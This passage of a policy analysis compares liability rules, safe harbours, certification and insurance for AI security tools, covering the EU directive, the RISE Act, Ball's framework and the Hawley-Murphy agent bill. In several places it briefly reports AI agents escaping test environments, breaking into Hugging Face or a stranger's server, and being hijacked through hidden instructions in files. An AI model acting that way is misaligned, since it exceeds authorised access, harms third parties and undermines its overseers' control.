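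| Who updates the standard? | Courts, case by case | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after public consultation | The same agency, every year, with emergency additions to the worst practices |

Dempsey objects to relying on process mainly because NIST's framework lets each developer define its own risks. A developer that underestimates them can choose weak safeguards, document every step and still comply. CrowdStrike's 2024 outage shows how this might work with a defensive tool. The company had a real testing process beforehand, so a loosely written process standard might well have protected it. Under a product standard, liability would have depended on whether the sensor could read past the end of a list, a well-known weakness that MITRE tracks. But Dempsey would limit liability to flaws that someone exploits to cause damage, and no attacker exploited this one. Read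 literally, his proposal would not cover the outage, though a legislator could easily extend it to crashes.

Product lists also fall short for defensive AI because they identify bad code, and a tool can contain no bad code and still miss a third of attacks. A process rule that required vendors to test each version against planted flaws and publish the results would deal with this better. For defensive AI, I would use the product list for the tool's own security and a process rule for how well it detects attacks.

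Keeping the lists current may be easier than it sounds. Dempsey noted that close to half of the most exploited weaknesses had appeared on MITRE's list every year since it began in 2019. But AI agents add new weaknesses, such as obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file, and a list updated once a year could be several months behind new attacks. The emergency additions would help if the agency had enough staff to make them.

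Bambauer and Teplinsky acknowledged that vendors might do only what the safe harbour required, as the most heavily liable vendors did in the economic model. They suggested strict requirements and public funding for precautions beyond them. They would also let developers choose at first between certifying themselves and paying for an outside audit, hoping the choice would help buyers judge quality. A vendor that certified itself could still favour paperwork over testing.

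Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, doubted that lawsuits were the right tool and argued instead for making vendors' development processes transparent, building on the rules for federal suppliers. Musser (2025) pointed out that most proposals define when a vendor is liable but neglect how much it should pay, even though a single flawed update can cause losses greater than the vendor's annual revenue. A vendor liable for such losses could go bankrupt before most victims received anything.

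All of these proposals also lack evidence. Bambauer and Teplinsky's *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (2024) concedes that there is little good data on which practices improve code, or by how much. Large companies could exploit this uncertainty by lobbying for expensive requirements that do little for security but keep smaller competitors out.

### What the Trump administration did with the plan

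The Trump administration's cyber strategy, published on March 6, 2026, abandons the 2023 plan's attempt to shift liability to software makers, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The administration had already reversed stricter security requirements for companies that sell software to the government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) explains. Lipner's alternative depended on such requirements.

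The new strategy promises to streamline regulation and "address liability", CFO Dive reported, but that phrase could mean either more protection for companies or more responsibility. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the government did not want to push a "compliance checklist" onto industry, according to The Record. Since then, the administration's specific plans have mostly concerned relief for companies that report incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, has demanded that AI's creators be liable for what they build. Vendors of defensive AI make software and often create AI as well, so it is unclear which policy would apply to them.

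Britain may move closer to the EU on software liability. In October 2026 its government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, although Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, noted that the promise was one bullet point in a 166-page budget document.

### What the two sides would need to measure

The directive requires EU countries to publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the European Commission to collect them in a public database. By December 9, 2030, the Commission must also report on the directive's costs and benefits, the availability of liability insurance and how the EU compares with other developed countries. But the database will leave out settlements and most small claims, and neither the database nor the report has to measure whether software became safer.

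To compare the two approaches, researchers would need the same figures from both sides:

- **Testing:** the share of planted flaws that each tool misses, and the share of its updates that crash machines.
- **Disclosure:** how many serious faults the vendor reported before an outsider found them, and how long it took.
- **Adoption:** how many hospitals and small businesses use the tools, what they pay, and how much later a product goes on sale in Europe than in the United States.

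The EU's new reporting duties should supply some of the disclosure figures. The United States has no equivalent for most software vendors, so researchers there would have to rely on voluntary reports and outside tests.

Even with good data, a simple comparison between the European and American markets could mislead. Most vendors sell nearly the same software in both, so extra testing for Europe would also protect American customers, and the two markets would look alike. A better comparison would be between vendors that sell in Europe and vendors that sell only in the United States, or between consumer and business products, since the directive covers few business losses. Researchers can compare prices and release dates directly, because these can differ between countries.

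The measurements should also start soon. Suppose the share of planted flaws that tools miss varies between tools with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and European liability cuts the average share by 5 points. A study that tested tools only afterwards would need about 63 in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. If researchers tested the same tools before and after, and the changes had a standard deviation of only 5 points, about 16 in each group would be enough. There may not be 63 comparable tools on the market, and researchers can test the 2026 versions later only if someone keeps copies of them.

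## Bills that would shield AI developers

The Biden administration's plan would have raised software makers' liability and offered careful ones a safe harbour in the same law. American legislators working on AI have since tended to propose either protecting developers from lawsuits or making them easier to sue, but not both. The protective proposals cover either a model's mistakes or crimes that people commit with it. Both matter for defensive AI, because criminals can also use a tool that finds security flaws for defenders.

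### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would give an AI developer immunity from civil lawsuits over its product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client.

Under the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), an error can be a false, misleading or incomplete output or action that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. It can also be a failure at any task the product expressly or implicitly claims to perform. Oddly, the foresight test would make a developer immune from liability for harm it could have foreseen but not for harm nobody could foresee. Plaintiffs rarely win negligence cases over unforeseeable harm, so this would matter mainly in a state that imposed strict liability.

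The user must be a "learned professional", meaning someone with a licence, certificate or other authorisation from a federal or state authority, who owes clients a duty of care and uses independent judgment when working with the tool. This limit keeps somebody answerable to the client. A patient can still sue a doctor who carelessly follows bad AI advice, and the doctor normally has insurance. American law already treats drug makers similarly, since they can usually meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor rather than the patient. Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) denies that the bill is "blanket immunity" and stresses that professionals must verify what the AI tells them. But if even a careful doctor could not have spotted the error, the doctor was not negligent and the developer is immune,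 so the patient recovers nothing.

To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before release and keep them current:

- **A model card** describes the training data, the tests and their results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards against errors. It must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers.
- **A model specification** sets out the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. These include hidden prompts, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers.

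The developer must also explain the product's known failure modes and suitable uses to the professionals who use it. The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and it does not bar state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new failure mode. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused.

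### Could a security analyst qualify?

Most security analysts would not count as learned professionals. States do not license them as they license doctors, and private organisations issue the best-known security certificates. An analyst on a hospital's staff also protects an employer rather than a client. An outside consultant has clients, but the bill requires that professional standards, codes of conduct or regulations govern that relationship. An analyst with a certificate that the Defense Department requires for a job could argue that a federal authority has authorised them to practise. A licensed engineer who secures a water plant's controls would have a better case.

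The analyst must also exercise independent judgment. A developer who reads and approves each patch from a tool like CodeMender exercises that judgment, but nobody does when an agent disconnects a machine without human approval.

The tool itself would easily qualify under the bill. Its vendor would count as a developer even if it only sold another company's model under its own brand. A missed attack is a failure at an advertised task, and so is a patch that crashes the machine it should protect. If Congress added security analysts to the bill's list of professions, the immunity would cover most failures of a tool that an analyst supervises. It would also bar claims by injured patients, because the bill does not limit the immunity to claims by the professional's client.

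The publication rules would then create a security risk. A vendor's hidden instructions might list the alerts an agent should ignore or the machines it must never disconnect, and an intruder could use both. The bill allows no redaction on security grounds. For defensive AI, legislators would need to let vendors show such details to a reviewer in confidence.

The 30-day deadline is also too long. If a vendor discovered on March 1 that its tool missed a new kind of ransomware, it could stay silent until March 31 and keep its immunity for attacks in the meantime. A vendor that released a new version every four weeks would replace each version before its documents were due, so its published test results could always describe an older model. A court might object, however, because the bill also requires developers to maintain the documents "continuously".

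The bill sets no minimum score, so a vendor could truthfully publish that its tool missed 40% of planted flaws and still be immune. Publication might lead vendors to test more if buyers compared the figures, but the effect would have to be large to offset the lost liability. In the economic model, the vendor with a 10% baseline liability has $10 million of liability and $5 million of reputation at stake. If the bill removed the liability, publication would have to triple the reputational loss to $15 million to keep the vendor spending $0.73 million on testing.

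The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since its introduction, and PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists no activity on it. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Protection in exchange for a certificate

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, has proposed a shield with a stricter entry condition. Under the plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), the government could authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and check that developers meet them. Developers could join voluntarily, and those that earned a certificate would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

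Ball suggests that good governance of frontier AI might encourage, among other things, resistance to hidden instructions, monitoring for illicit requests, and access for government testers before release. A certifier could test for much of this. He prefers to regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers now change their models almost weekly. Regulating companies would suit a changing product better than a SAFETY Act approval does.

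The shield would help a vendor of defensive AI mainly if a criminal bought its flaw-finding tool and used it against someone else. It would not cover a missed attack or a bad patch. It would not have helped OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, because no customer was misusing the agents. It also leaves consumer protection and civil rights law in place, so a state attorney general could still sue under those laws.

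An invented example shows when a certificate would change what such a vendor does. Each year there is a 5% chance that a criminal uses its tool to cause $40 million of harm. Checking customers' identities would cost $0.6 million and cut the chance to 1%, preventing $1.6 million of expected harm. In this example, the certificate requires the checks, and reputation and the certifier's fee are left out.

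| Share of the harm the vendor would expect to pay | Without a certificate scheme | With a certificate scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | No checks | No checks, because the protection is worth less than $0.6 million |
| 30% to 37.5% | No checks | Joins and makes the checks |
| Above 37.5% | Makes the checks | Joins and makes the checks, but no longer pays for the remaining harm |

Courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's crime, so many vendors would probably be in the top row. A certificate could do more if it also helped a vendor win customers or buy insurance.

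### Who pays the certifier?

California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025 to put a similar idea into law. Under an early version, the attorney general would have chosen private certifiers, and certified developers would have gained protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Legislators later rewrote the bill so that a new state commission would choose the certifiers.

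Critics of such schemes object that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. A certifier that failed too many clients would lose business to a more lenient one.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for this worry. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent a second team to recheck some of the readings. They reported in 2013 that auditors under the old arrangement systematically recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. Auditors under the new arrangement reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less.

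Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom", and part of his answer is government oversight of the certifiers. The early version of SB 813 was more specific about that oversight. The attorney general could have removed a certifier that lost its independence from the industry, used obsolete methods or ignored its own plan. A certifier could also have lost its status if a model it approved caused significant harm.

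These safeguards would help, but they act late. A lenient certifier could approve weak tools for years before a serious failure exposed it. If there were only two or three certifiers, officials might also hesitate to remove one, since its clients could suddenly lose their protection. Under an arrangement like Gujarat's, a state would not have to wait for a disaster. It could assign each vendor a certifier at random, pay certifiers from pooled fees and repeat a sample of their planted-flaw tests. The drawback is that developers could no longer choose between certifiers, and Ball sees that competition as a way to discover which approach works.

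### Shields with few or no conditions

The White House's National Policy Framework of March 20, 2026 recommends that Congress stop states from holding developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models. It would not require any test or certificate in return. States could still enforce laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, but they could not regulate AI development.

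Tran points out that a user's misconduct is hard to separate from a flaw in the product. She expects this uncertainty to affect state legislators before it reaches the courts. A specific design rule, such as a requirement that chatbots respond to suicidal users with a crisis protocol, would probably survive a legal challenge. A broad duty to keep monitoring how people use a system would be more vulnerable, because a developer could argue that the state was really punishing it for its users' behaviour.

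A hijacked defensive agent raises the same problem, because a criminal has used it unlawfully but a better agent would have resisted the hijacking. A state law requiring vendors to watch for hijackings could face the challenge Tran describes.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go further for the largest disasters. It would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion in property damage, if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. California has required large developers to publish similar documents since January 2026, so they would have to do little more to meet the publication requirement.

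OpenAI supported the Illinois bill in spring 2026 and Anthropic opposed it, so the leading developers disagree about what protection they should have. OpenAI had also proposed in 2025 relief from state AI laws for developers that worked voluntarily with the federal government. In autumn 2026 it told Roll Call that it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which leaves open what it would accept on liability.

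California law, meanwhile, now stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

### Bills that would add liability

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) compares AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the maker. According to the contents of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill would cover harm to businesses as well as consumers, and it has a separate title on "unconscionable" limits on liability.

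Such a law could have a large effect on business software. In the earlier hospital example, the contract capped the hospital's recovery at $300,000 and the clinics recovered nothing. If the bill removed both barriers and each victim had an even chance of proving carelessness, the vendor would expect to pay $6 million of the $12 million loss, and its baseline liability would rise from 7% to 50%. In the economic model, the vendor would then increase its spending on testing from $0.55 million to $2.32 million, and its tool's failure rate would fall from about 13% to 6%.

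The vendor's costs for testing and compensation would rise by about $39,000 per customer. Each customer's expected losses would fall by about $69,000 even before compensation. An informed customer would accept that exchange, but one who underestimated the risk would see only a higher price. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

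Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. If Congress made audits compulsory, it would not need to offer a shield to obtain them. Trahan's later draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), which would help the clinics and patients whom current law serves badly.

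### The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking by agents

On October 1, 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is hard to apply when nobody told an agent to break in. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, the bill would create criminal and civil liability for both operators and developers of agents:

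- An operator would be liable for knowingly and recklessly letting its agent cause hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison. The standard for developers is stricter than the one Hawley first described. He had spoken of "reckless" design, but a developer can leave out a reasonable safeguard without being reckless.

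Every vendor of a flaw-finding tool like CodeMender knows that its agent can hack, so under this bill the vendor's defence would depend entirely on its safeguards. If a hospital gave an agent an outdated list of the hospital's internet addresses, and the agent broke into a server at an address that now belonged to a stranger, a court would probably ask whether the vendor had made the agent confirm who owned an address before attacking it. That question is useful because it would push vendors to limit what their agents can do.

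The bill could also discourage companies from recording escapes in testing, unless Congress added protection for incident reports. The phrase "should have known" only partly offsets this, because companies would gain less by not looking for escapes but would still face a risk from keeping written records. Criminal penalties might also drive small vendors out of the market, since insurance and contracts don't normally cover criminal fines.

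Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who doubted that the current statute covers these hacks, was also unsure that amending it would help. He told Johnson that such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral". LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, suggested adding civil remedies, namely a right for consumers to sue over agents' cyberattacks and strict liability for serious injuries and deaths.

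The bill's prospects are uncertain. Hawley is at odds with the White House and much of his party, and other Republicans at the September hearing stressed competition with China. Like the RISE Act, the bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

### What the proposals would add to current practice

Leading developers already test their models and publish some of the results. On September 29, 2026, several of them also signed a White House commitment to "layers of controls and audits", which President Trump called "morally binding". A liability shield that required only an audit would therefore add little to what these companies have already promised, though it would make the promise easier to enforce. It could have more effect on a small security vendor that had made no such promise.

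| Proposal | Testing required | Who would check | More than leading developers do now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | No particular test or score | A court, if someone sued | Not in testing, but it would require them to publish more of their hidden instructions |
| Ball's framework | Whatever the chosen certifier requires | A private body under government oversight | Depends on how strict the certifiers are |
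| SB 813, early version | Whatever the certifier's approved plan requires | A private body that the attorney general could remove | Depends on the plan |
| White House framework | None | Nobody | No |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No particular test or score | A court, if someone sued | No |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | No particular test, but reasonable safeguards | Prosecutors and courts, after a hack | Probably, at least for containing agents, given the summer's escapes |

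None of these bills sets a minimum detection rate, which would address missed attacks, or requires staged release, which would address faulty updates. Those are the two failures that matter most to a hospital buying a defensive tool.

### Insurance instead of immunity

Legislators could also leave liability in place and rely on insurers to check vendors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could work for AI agents. Insurers would test an agent before covering it, much as some now test clients' networks, and use its scores to set the premium. They would require regular retesting, monitor the agent's safeguards and help fix weaknesses. They could also require a written forensic report before paying a large claim.

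An insurer has a stronger reason than a certifier to be strict, because it pays when it is wrong. Suppose an insurer covers a vendor for up to $10 million and misses poor testing that leaves the tool with a 20% chance of failure instead of 10%. If a failure would use up the full $10 million, the insurer's expected loss rises by $1 million. A certifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee and might lose its licence years later. An insurer can also lower the premium a little for each improvement, while a certifier gives vendors no further reward once they pass.

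Insurance may also be better for adoption than a liability shield. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors, and more than 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. A developer's shield does not reassure these customers, because it leaves them with more of the loss, but a policy that paid them after a failure would. However, these are executives' stated views, and they don't show how much executives would pay for cover.

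One reason for caution is that Trout's employer and other insurers would gain from the market the report describes. Cyber insurers have also behaved quite differently in practice, since the lawyers they appoint after a breach often advise against a written report. The report itself finds that many insurers already cover AI agents without having priced the risk. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

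The effect of insurance on testing also depends on liability. If a vendor expects to pay only 10% of the harm, an accurately priced policy gives it a reason to spend the same $0.73 million on testing as before. Compulsory insurance would matter more for the start-up in the economic model, which had only $8 million to lose and spent $0.26 million on testing. It would raise that spending to $0.73 million if the start-up expected to pay 10% of the harm, and to $3.58 million under full liability. If the law removed the liability, the insurer would have no claims to pay and no reason to test.

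The largest risk is a failure in a shared model, since three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from such failures for now, because they cannot yet insure them. For catastrophes, they suggest a mutual insurer jointly owned by frontier developers, bonds that pay out after a disaster, and government backing. Until something of that kind exists, a hospital could hold a good policy for its security agent that does not cover losses from a widespread failure of the underlying model.
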